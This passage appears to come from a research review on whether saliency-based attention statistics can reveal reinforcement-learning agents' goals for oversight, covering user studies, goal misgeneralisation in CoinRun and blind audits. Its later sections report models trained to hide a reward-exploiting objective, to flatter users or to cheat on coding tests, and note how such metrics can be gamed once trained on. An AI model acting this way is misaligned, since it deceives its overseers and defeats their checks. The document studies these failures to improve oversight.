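Cole and colleagues guarded against this by developing their own classifier on recordings from 124 people, then retraining and testing it on recordings from 77 others. The general pattern of results was the same. Their participants searched a scene, memorised it or rated how pleasant it was. The classifier did better with eye positions in time order than with a picture of the same eye movements, so some of the information about the task was in the order and timing. The h-profile discards this kind of information because it averages over separate inputs.

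How well a task can be identified also depends on which tasks are compared. Judging a photograph's decade and judging the wealth of the people in it both give a viewer reason to look at clothes and furniture. Borji and colleagues mention an earlier study with more distinct tasks, in which accuracy for four tasks was above 80%.

### Shares of looking time

The closest human counterpart to an attention statistic comes from Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*. They had 144 people look at Repin's painting with Yarbus's seven tasks, for as long as they liked. They divided the painting into seven regions (the background, the furniture, the children, the maid, the returning man, his mother and his wife) and calculated the share of looking time that went to each region in each viewing. A classifier given only these shares identified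 the task 51.7% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance.

Some tasks produced obvious patterns of attention. When people estimated how long the man had been away, they spent more than half of their looking time on him. But the classifier often misclassified the task of remembering clothes as the task of estimating ages, because both require looking at the people but not the furniture. It also confused the question about the family's circumstances with free viewing and with remembering where everything was.

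An accuracy of 51.7% is impressive for a classifier that uses only seven numbers. Having only one painting probably helped it exceed Borji and Itti's result. A classifier can learn that time spent looking at this particular man suggests a question about his absence, but that doesn't help with a photograph he isn't in. All participants also did the tasks in the same order, so some of the accuracy may come from differences between a first look at the painting and a seventh.

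An overseer who wants to use an attention statistic this way would also need examples from the same game, labelled with the correct goals. Those labels are difficult to get for an agent. Fačevicová and colleagues could tell people what to do and reasonably assume they did it, but an agent's training reward is not a reliable label for its goal.

### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a pattern of attention should change our view of an agent's goal. If g is a possible goal and A is the pattern we observed, then

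P(g | A) = P(A | g) · P(g) / Σₕ P(A | h) · P(h)

P(g) is the probability of the goal before we see the saliency map, P(A | g) is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the pattern, and the sum runs over all the goals we are considering.

Take Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and loses a life when a ghost catches her. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and during that time she can eat them. Suppose an agent has one of four equally likely goals: hunting ghosts, surviving, losing a life or eating dots. Ghosts are important for hunting and for surviving, so let them be salient with probability 0.7 under either goal. An agent trying to lose a life needs to find a ghost but has no reason to tell the ghosts apart, so let the probability be 0.5, and let it be 0.4 for an agent that mostly follows dots. If we then see salient ghosts, the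 probability of hunting is

0.7 × 0.25 / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.30

The table also shows what happens if we next see the agent chase a blue ghost, assuming that the chase and the saliency are independent given the goal. The probabilities of salient ghosts and of chases are invented.

| Goal | Probability of salient ghosts | After seeing salient ghosts | Probability of chasing a blue ghost | After seeing both |
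|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt ghosts | 0.7 | 30% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Survive | 0.7 | 30% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Lose a life | 0.5 | 22% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Eat dots | 0.4 | 17% | 0.2 | 10% |

Salient ghosts raise hunting and surviving only from 25% to 30%, and don't help at all to decide between them. More frames would not change this. If we looked at 100 independent frames and found salient ghosts in 70, losing a life and eating dots would become very unlikely, but hunting and surviving would each be at almost exactly 50%. For any two goals, the rule implies

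P(g₁ | A) / P(g₂ | A) = [P(A | g₁) / P(A | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

and the first factor on the right is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 however often we repeat the observation.

This problem arises because opposite goals can require the same information. It would exist even if the saliency map perfectly measured the agent's dependence on its input, so it is separate from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

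A more specific statistic might distinguish the goals better. Blue ghosts are harmless, so an agent trying to survive can mostly ignore them, while an agent hunting ghosts needs to know where they are. If blue ghosts were salient with probability 0.8 for the hunting agent and 0.2 for the surviving agent, observing a salient blue ghost would favour hunting by four to one. Averaging the saliency of ghosts over the whole game would hide this difference, so it would make sense to report attention separately for situations in which the possible goals require different information.

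The calculation also depends on which goals are listed. If the agent's actual goal is an unlisted one, such as staying in one corner of the maze, the rule will still divide 100% among the four listed goals.

### What people conclude from a saliency map

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can infer an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions. They trained a Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals, similar to those in the example. One agent got +1 for every dot, another got +1 for every energy pill and every blue ghost it ate, a third got +0.5 for every time step it stayed alive, and the last got −0.5 for every time step, which rewards dying quickly.

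They recruited 100 people online and asked each 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed an explanation of one agent's decision in one situation, and the participant chose among the four goals.

| Explanation | What it presents | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The agent playing on from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | The rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
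| Action description | The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the image that most influence the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, and the difference from 22.5% is small enough to be chance, so participants learned nothing useful about the goal from the saliency maps. A poor choice of saliency method is unlikely to explain the result, because Huber and colleagues had found that the method used, SARFA, was the best for locating what influences an Atari agent's choice of action.

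Towers and colleagues also found that for every goal, the most common answer to the saliency questions was wrong:

| Agent's training reward | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Eating dots | Pills and ghosts |
| Pills and ghosts | Surviving |
| Surviving | Pills and ghosts |
| Losing a life | Eating dots |

They conclude that people consistently misread the maps, because people and networks differ about which features matter for a goal. The confusion between hunting and surviving would be expected if both agents depend on the ghosts. But the evidence for consistent misreading is weaker than it seems. If everyone had guessed at random, there would have been a three in four chance that the correct answer was not the most common one for a given goal, and about a 32% chance that this happened for all four goals. The clearest misreading was of the agent that tried to lose a life, which 37 of 100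 answers described as eating dots. Random guessing usually produces fewer such answers, but people with no idea may also favor eating dots because it is the ordinary goal.

The evidence of overconfidence is more convincing. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 23.9% of those 188 were correct. Confidence was a better guide with videos, where about 56% of confident answers and 60% of very confident answers were correct. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy, so such ratings are a poor way to evaluate saliency maps. Objective tests are uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents of this kind, only 16 of which included any user study.

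The videos probably did better because they show behaviour, but people misread ordinary play too. Slightly more people thought the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts (46 answers) than identified its goal correctly (41). An agent collecting pills has to travel the same corridors as one collecting dots, so a short video may not include a moment when the two would act differently.

Forecasts of reward gave a similar result. People recognised the agent trained to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards. Accuracy was close to chance for the other three agents, which all predicted positive rewards.

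This study provides only limited evidence about attention statistics. The participants were members of the public who spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, and some said that the explanations confused them. Each question showed a single saliency map, and each goal had only one agent. A classifier given the average saliency per object from hundreds of agents might do much better, just as classifiers identified tasks from recordings that human judges could not interpret. The two-ball Pong experiment by Beylier and colleagues suggests that this is possible, since profiles differed clearly with the reward. However, such a classifier would identify the training reward, which may differ from the agent's goal.

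### Where saliency maps have helped people

Greydanus and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they tested whether people could spot an agent that cheats. They trained one group of agents to copy an expert agent, and added "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame to show the action the expert would most probably choose. A second group of agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. All the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

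The saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups of agents in all three games tested. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent with random hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
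| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the saliency maps, 67.7% of the students also named the hint pixels as the information the cheating agent mainly used. The study had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing. But the students' comments give the "green dots" as the reason they changed their minds, and the plain videos give no reason to suspect those dots.

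Bayes' rule may explain why this worked when identifying goals did not. An agent that copies the hints has to depend on the hint pixels, while an agent trained with random hints gains nothing from doing so. If the pixels are salient with probability 0.9 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second, seeing them highlighted raises the probability of cheating from 50% to 95%. The students also only had to judge what information an agent used, which is easier than identifying its goal. Both agents had learned to imitate the same expert, so their goals did not obviously differ.

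Scrambling the hint pixels would test for cheating more directly, but someone has to suspect those pixels first. Here the saliency map gave a reason to suspect them that the agent's behaviour did not, which makes this the most convincing use of saliency in any of the user studies.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied how well 124 people, none of them computer science students, understood an agent after watching it make 14 decisions in a simple war game. Each time, the agent had to attack one of four objects, which could be friendly or hostile. One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions,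 and the researchers scored their descriptions.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Comparing everyone who saw saliency maps with everyone who did not gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086). The same comparison for reward bars was significant (p = 0.012).

The content of the descriptions is more relevant to goals than the scores. Of the 46 people who said that the agent was trying to maximise its total score, 36 had seen the reward bars. The saliency maps seem to have helped people notice changes in behaviour. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. The sample is small, but it makes sense that people learn about goals from expected rewards, and about changes in behaviour from changes in what influences the agent.

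Participants also had to predict each of the 14 decisions. For three of them, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. One participant with both tried to combine the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and a supposed preference for strong enemies, but the agent simply attacked the weakest enemy. Anderson and colleagues had described the maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which invites comparison with human gaze. They did not try other descriptions, so we don't know whether a more literal one would have improved the predictions.

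### The coin at the end of the level

Each of the four training rewards in the Ms. Pac-Man study was meant to produce agents with the corresponding goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) showed that training can fail to do this even when the reward is exactly what the designers want. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent acts capably in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one, and so gets little reward.

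Their best-known example is CoinRun, the platform game in which agents ran past a coin that researchers had moved. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent could therefore collect every coin by learning to reach the coin, reach the wall or keep moving right.

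Measuring attention in these training levels can't show which of the three goals the agent learned. If the coin is highly salient, the agent might be heading for the coin, or it might be heading for the wall and using the coin as a sign that the wall is near. Even if the coin has low saliency, it could still be the goal, because the agent could find it by looking for the large wall next to it. Obstacles and enemies would be salient in all three cases, since the agent has to get past them whatever its goal is.

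Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps using the gradient of the agent's value estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes also highlighted enemies and moving saws. They conclude that the wall seemed more important to the value estimate than the coin, but that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin. So they compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference.

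That result concerns the value estimate, which doesn't choose the agent's actions. To learn what the policy was doing, they tested it in two modified versions of the game that separate the possible goals. In one, they put the coin in random places, and in the other, they let the agent pass through the end wall.

| Possible goal | Coin always at the end | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
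| Reach the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the wall | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the wall | Goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Went to the end | Usually went to the wall | Went through every time (114 of 114) |

Moving the coin shows that the agent was not mainly pursuing it, and the passable wall shows that the agent was not trying to reach the wall. "Move right" is the only goal of the three that fits all the results. But the value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, so the agent's policy and value estimate had generalised differently. A researcher who used the saliency of the value estimate to explain the agent's movements would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

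The coin may still have had a small effect. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often than they calculated it would if the coin were invisible to it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the tests.

Another of their games shows why attention to a useful object is especially hard to interpret. An agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. In the training mazes, keys would be salient both for an agent that collects them only to open chests and for one that collects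 them for their own sake, so only a maze with spare keys can distinguish the two agents.

Langosco and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to infer goals, but they apply it to an agent's path instead of its attention. For a recorded path τ and a possible reward function R,

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

Langosco and colleagues first ask whether the path is better explained by some goal or by a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. In a simple grid, they constructed paths that led efficiently to the target's former location, and the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal was behind them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route, the probability was about 7%. This separates an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost. They say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide beforehand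 how probable each goal should be. The calculation also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same path, so it works best on paths from altered environments.

### Colour or shape?

Researchers can misread even a choice test if they assume that an agent sees the options as they do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line was in the way. It seemed to have learned to pursue the line's colour rather than its shape.

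Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They varied only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes per choice. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

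Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. If the agents were pursuing yellow, they should have rejected the green line as well.

The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. Each image consists of three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. This is what each object looks like in the two relevant grids if the background is black:

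| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid. If it relies on the green one, it can see a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem when it has to choose between them. Given a yellow gem and a green line, the same agent goes to the line, because it looks exactly like the line it trained on. The agent's apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore have been an inability to detect the red line.

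Several results support this account. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made all the backgrounds black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many showed no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The researchers suspect that most of the original agents relied on green because the background textures were distributed unevenly among the colours. The account is incomplete, since one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape also affected its choices.

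An attention statistic for the training mazes would not have revealed any of this, because the yellow line was the only target there and all the saliency on targets would fall on it whichever grid the agent used. Saliency maps also usually combine the colours into one score per pixel, as Langosco and colleagues did for CoinRun. Separate maps for red and green might have suggested the right explanation much sooner, but confirming it would still have required giving the agent a choice between differently coloured lines.

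The result also depended on the individual agent. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed, and gave them 11 choices. Only one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers found this preference only because they tested every agent separately, since an average over all 512 would have hidden it.

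## What would make an attention statistic trustworthy for oversight?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each of their agents 11 choices to find out what it was pursuing. An overseer would rather use a table of saliency shares than run such tests, but only if the shares measure what they are labeled as measuring. Psychologists have long had to check whether tests of intelligence or anxiety measure those traits, and the methods they developed in the 1950s also apply to attention statistics.

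### Construct validity

Hooge and colleagues distinguish concepts that researchers can measure almost directly, such as the speed of an eye movement, from concepts that they have to measure through an observable substitute. Someone who studies cheerfulness might count smiles. Attention also needs a substitute, and different substitutes may give different results.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate a test when there is no accepted standard to compare it with. They suggested starting from a theory that links the concept the test is meant to measure, or *construct*, to things we can observe, and checking those links. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before an exam. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named for, and the evidence for it comes from many such predictions. When a prediction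 fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two requirements in 1959. Different methods of measuring the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and measurements of different constructs should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). They recommended measuring at least two constructs with at least two methods, since two scores may correlate only because they come from the same kind of test.

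Suppose we have 40 Breakout agents. For each one, we add up the raw LRP relevance on the bricks and on the ball, and we record how much reward the agent loses when the bricks or the ball change colour. The table gives invented correlations across the agents for a good statistic and a poor one.

| Pair of measurements | Good statistic | Poor statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance on bricks, loss when bricks change | 0.7 | 0.3 |
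| Relevance on bricks, loss when ball changes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Relevance on bricks, relevance on ball | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The poor statistic predicts the effect of changing the ball just as well as the effect of changing the bricks, so it isn't specific to bricks. This may be because raw relevance grows with the network's output, which would give some agents high relevance on everything. Converting the totals to shares removes that problem, but with only two objects the shares sum to 1, so their correlation is −1 whatever the agents do. Comparing relevance with behaviour is therefore more informative than comparing two relevance scores.

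Beylier and colleagues tested both kinds of validity by recolouring the bricks and then, as a control, the score display and wall. But most of the variation in brick attention was between two pairs of algorithms, which also differ in many other ways. A correlation among agents trained with the same algorithm would be stronger evidence.

### Seven checks

There are no agreed standards for attention statistics, so the pass conditions here are proposals.

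| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| State whether the claim is about dependence, use, tracking or a goal | The claim predicts the result of a specific experiment and could turn out false |
| Fix the objects, size correction and frames in advance | Another team can compute the same number from written instructions |
| Repeat with new random seeds and new frames | The difference of interest is clearly larger than the variation from either source |
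| Compare with untrained networks | The trained agent's value lies outside the range for untrained networks on the same frames |
| Change the environment's state | Agents with more saliency on an object respond more when it changes, but not when a control object changes |
| Test agents that behave alike in training but have different known goals | Analysts who don't know the goals identify them better than chance |
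| Predict new behaviour | Predictions are more accurate with the statistic than with behavioural records alone |

Choosing the procedure in advance matters because an attention statistic can be computed in many ways. Four saliency methods, two size rules, three margins around each object and two outputs to explain give 48 versions. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious difference between two groups of agents, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. The versions are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results can easily be misled.

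Frames and seeds cause different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an agent's brick share varies between frames with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average over 50 independent frames has a standard error of 20/√50, or about 3 points, so a difference between shares of 60% and 58% would mean little. Using the same frames for both agents makes the comparison more precise, but the result may be specific to those frames. Extra frames can't show what training with another seed would produce. That matters for claims about an algorithm, but an overseer assessing one agent needs the value for that agent.

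Comparing a trained network with untrained ones can show that training changed the statistic, but not which layers the statistic depends on, so researchers should also randomise the output layer alone.

Researchers should also test their software on a policy with a known answer, such as the two-input Pong policy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an error in which the software read the wrong entry in LIME's output and so reversed the direction of every effect. The resulting explanations predicted the network's behaviour worse than a constant would. The developers now check that the software gives the right sign for a model whose output is known to rise with one input.

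### Does the statistic add anything to watching the agent?

Even an accurate attention statistic can be useless to an overseer who could learn the same thing by watching the agent. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this for language models. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts.

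An AI analyst saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote a rule that might explain them, and used it to predict the model's other decisions. Some analysts also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The tools included gradient saliency, which scores each fact, and relevance patching, which passes relevance backward through the network much as LRP does. The table gives the results for models not trained to explain themselves.

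| Information the analyst received | Correct predictions | Score for naming the right facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Ten decisions and gradient saliency | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |

Attribution helped analysts much more with finding the relevant facts than with predicting decisions. With rules that used four facts, relevance patching raised the score for naming facts, which counts both missed facts and wrongly named ones, from 34.0% to 56.7%, but raised correct predictions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Knowing that a model uses a car's price and age is not enough to predict whether it will buy the car, because the decision also depends on the cut-off for each and how they combine. An object's share of saliency leaves out the same information.

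Some of the improvement in predictions might also be possible without looking inside the models. A program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples, without attribution, predicted 77.1% of decisions correctly. That is close to the result with gradient saliency, although the program had the advantage of being given the form of the rules. An attention statistic should therefore predict decisions better than the best available analysis of the behavioural records.

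Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the recorded decisions, V any explanation the model gives, X a new case, Y the model's decision in that case, and W the tool's output. For the best possible analyst,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If I is 0.005 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. If the recordings already show what a Pong agent will do in the new situation, I is zero and no saliency map can improve the prediction. Attribution should therefore help most when there are few records, and with only three recorded decisions, relevance patching did improve accuracy by about 10 points.

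Another analysis measured what each tool's scores depended on. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores was explained by whether a fact was in the hidden rule, and only 3% by which fact was being scored. For the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activity into words, the figures were 2% and 47%. A similar analysis of attention statistics could show how much an object's score depends on the agent's use of it and how much on its size or brightness.

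These models are far simpler to analyse than a game-playing agent because their input is ten named facts and their rules are short. Most of the other tools did no better than the recorded decisions alone. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations directly into predictors, so the results don't depend on an analyst's skill. But these predictors add up separate effects, so an explanation gets no credit for information about how inputs interact, such as the fact that the ball in Pong matters only when it is approaching.

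### Blind audits with planted goals

In a 2025 study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way it earned reward and to hide this objective. Three of four teams that audited the model without knowing the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and a count of successful teams doesn't show how much each tool contributed.

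Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which could examine the same model many times with a different tool each time. They made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. The investigator talked to a model, used whatever tool it had, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any was right.

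With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity helped with some models and worsened results with others. None of the 13 configurations included input attribution, so the benchmark doesn't show whether saliency would help.

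It does show that finding relevant evidence is not enough. One of the models cheated on programming problems by writing programs that worked only for the test cases. A tool for detecting meaningful patterns in a network's activity found features related to programming problems and their input formats, but the investigator still asked general coding questions and usually missed the cheating. Someone who sees a bright score display on a saliency map could have the same difficulty, because they still have to work out what the agent might be doing with the score.

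Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A statistic that passes testing on one type of agent could therefore fail on another. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would lead investigators to accuse a model that had none.

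### Cues that nobody suspects

Saliency maps risk wrongly indicating that a network relies on a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to judge age from the tag. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In networks trained without the cue, this happened less than 10% of the time.

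They then gave both kinds of network images that contained the tag, and measured how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means that the two maps are identical. These are the results for X-rays and for a task of recognising dog breeds:

| Saliency method | X-rays: relies on tag | X-rays: clean | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
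| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog images, the gradient maps of the clean networks highlighted the tag slightly more cleanly than those of the networks that relied on it. An overseer who saw only such a map might misidentify which network relied on the tag. The maps are a poor guide to whether the tag decides the prediction, but they aren't necessarily wrong about dependence, because the tag may have slightly affected the clean networks' outputs without changing their predictions.

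Adebayo and colleagues also considered an analyst who does not suspect the cue and has only images without it. They compared maps from clean and cue-reliant networks on such images and concluded that the maps could not reliably reveal the problem. For gradient maps of X-rays, the similarity was 0.37, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But maps from two clean networks with different random seeds might differ just as much.

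Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) addressed this in a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by training 100 cue-reliant networks and 100 clean ones for each cue. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the other 30. On simple pictures of shapes with a stripe as the cue, the classifier was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 90.1% of the time on pictures that belonged to the class associated with the stripe but did not contain it. The maps therefore held information about the cue even when it was absent, although Cardozo and colleagues say people often cannot see this information.

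But the classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on this cue, and nobody can train one for a cue nobody has thought of. The result shows that the information exists, but it doesn't solve the overseer's problem unless a classifier trained on some cues also works for others.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The maps lowered the ratings but didn't lead people to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and given a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names.

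Saliency maps can expose an unsuspected cue if it is visible, localised and present in the frames that people inspect. In the experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, most students noticed that a Breakout agent was using hint pixels. Those pixels were visible in every frame, and the saliency maps clearly highlighted them. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, the methods tested did worst on a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

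An object-based statistic also has no separate entry for a cue that researchers have not labelled. If they had labelled only the ball, paddle and bricks, the hint pixels would have counted as background. Reporting what share of the saliency falls on the background, and checking where it is concentrated, would make such cues easier to find.

### A study with planted goals

CoinRun would suit a blind test of attention statistics, because researchers already know how to separate its possible goals. They could train 120 agents on a mixture of levels, some with the coin next to the end wall, some with it elsewhere and some with a wall that agents can pass through. A third of the agents would be rewarded for reaching the coin, a third for reaching the wall and a third for moving right. Since an agent may not learn the goal its reward suggests, the study would include only agents that act on the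 intended goal in new levels.

Analysts would see recordings and saliency maps only from levels with the coin next to a solid end wall, where all three goals lead to the same route. Small habits, such as jumping more often, might still reveal an agent's goal, so researchers should first confirm that analysts who see only the recordings identify the goal no better than chance.

Half of the agents would come with their goals labelled, for developing the statistic. The rest would be for testing, with the procedure already fixed. Analysts would work in four separate groups:

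| Group | Information in addition to the recordings |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The agent's attention statistic |
| 3 | Another agent's attention statistic, presented as this agent's |
| 4 | Ten runs in altered levels that the analysts design |

Analysts would name each agent's goal and predict where it would go in levels where the coin has been moved or the wall made passable. The false statistics control for the possibility that any table of numbers makes people think harder or feel more confident. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people were often confident in wrong answers that they had based on saliency maps.

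Guessing among three goals would get about 20 of the 60 test agents right. If each group agreed on one answer per agent, 27 correct answers would reject chance at the usual 5% level. The analysts given the true statistics should also clearly outperform those given false ones and those given only recordings.

They would probably do worse than the analysts who could alter the levels, because one run with the coin moved reveals a lot. If so, the statistic would be worth using only where altering the environment is difficult or expensive.

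The study also needs agents that are harder to classify. Some should pursue a goal absent from the labelled examples, such as following a particular enemy, and analysts should be able to answer "none of these". Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as Cardozo and colleagues' classifier. Others should train only on levels where the coin is next to the wall, so that any unintended goal arises without being deliberately trained in. Agents trained on mixed levels had to learn to tell the coin from the wall, which might make their saliency maps easier to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly worry that behaviours deliberately planted in their language models may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

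### When the statistic becomes a training target

Beylier and colleagues hope that attention profiles will eventually help researchers design rewards and shape what agents learn. Two recent methods already train models on measures of attention. This may improve the models, but it makes the same measures less useful for checking them.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained models that answer questions about images. People had drawn boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer, and the model's reward included

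alignment = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image

in addition to rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 19.3% in the original model to 30.1%. Similar training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so less than half of the increase came from rewarding saliency. This reward also raised the average score on nine tests of visual question answering by about 1.5%, which suggests that the model really did make better use of the images.

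The increase in alignment is weaker evidence, because training directly rewarded a higher alignment score. To save computation, the saliency method counts only each image region's direct contribution to the output, not influence that passes through other positions first. Suppose a model gets 2 units of direct influence from inside the box and 8 from outside, giving an alignment of 20%. If training moved 6 of the outside units to indirect routes, alignment would rise to 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, even though the model still depended on the background as much as before.

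In the main test of the saliency method, Gong and colleagues deleted the most salient pixels and measured the effect on the output. They used a smaller model that had not had the saliency training, so the test can't rule out that this training stopped the maps from identifying the pixels that matter, though nothing suggests that it did. Repeating the test on a model that has had the training would show whether the maps still identify those pixels.

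Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, trained the robot policy π₀.₅ for tasks such as plugging in a connector. They blurred parts of the camera images and measured how much worse the policy predicted the movements in human demonstrations. A small network learned to predict which regions mattered, and further training moved the policy's attention weights towards those regions. The share of attention weight on regions people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, and successful trials rose from 154 to 183 out of 200.

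Training did not use people's markings, so comparing attention with them is a better test than measuring the rewarded quantity itself. But training acted directly on the attention weights, and later layers can change the information they carry. Blurring the images again after training would show whether the policy's movements now depend more on the marked regions. Robustness improved less clearly than attention. In 20 trials per condition on one task, successes rose from 13 to 15 with clutter around the target and stayed at 11 under strong lighting.

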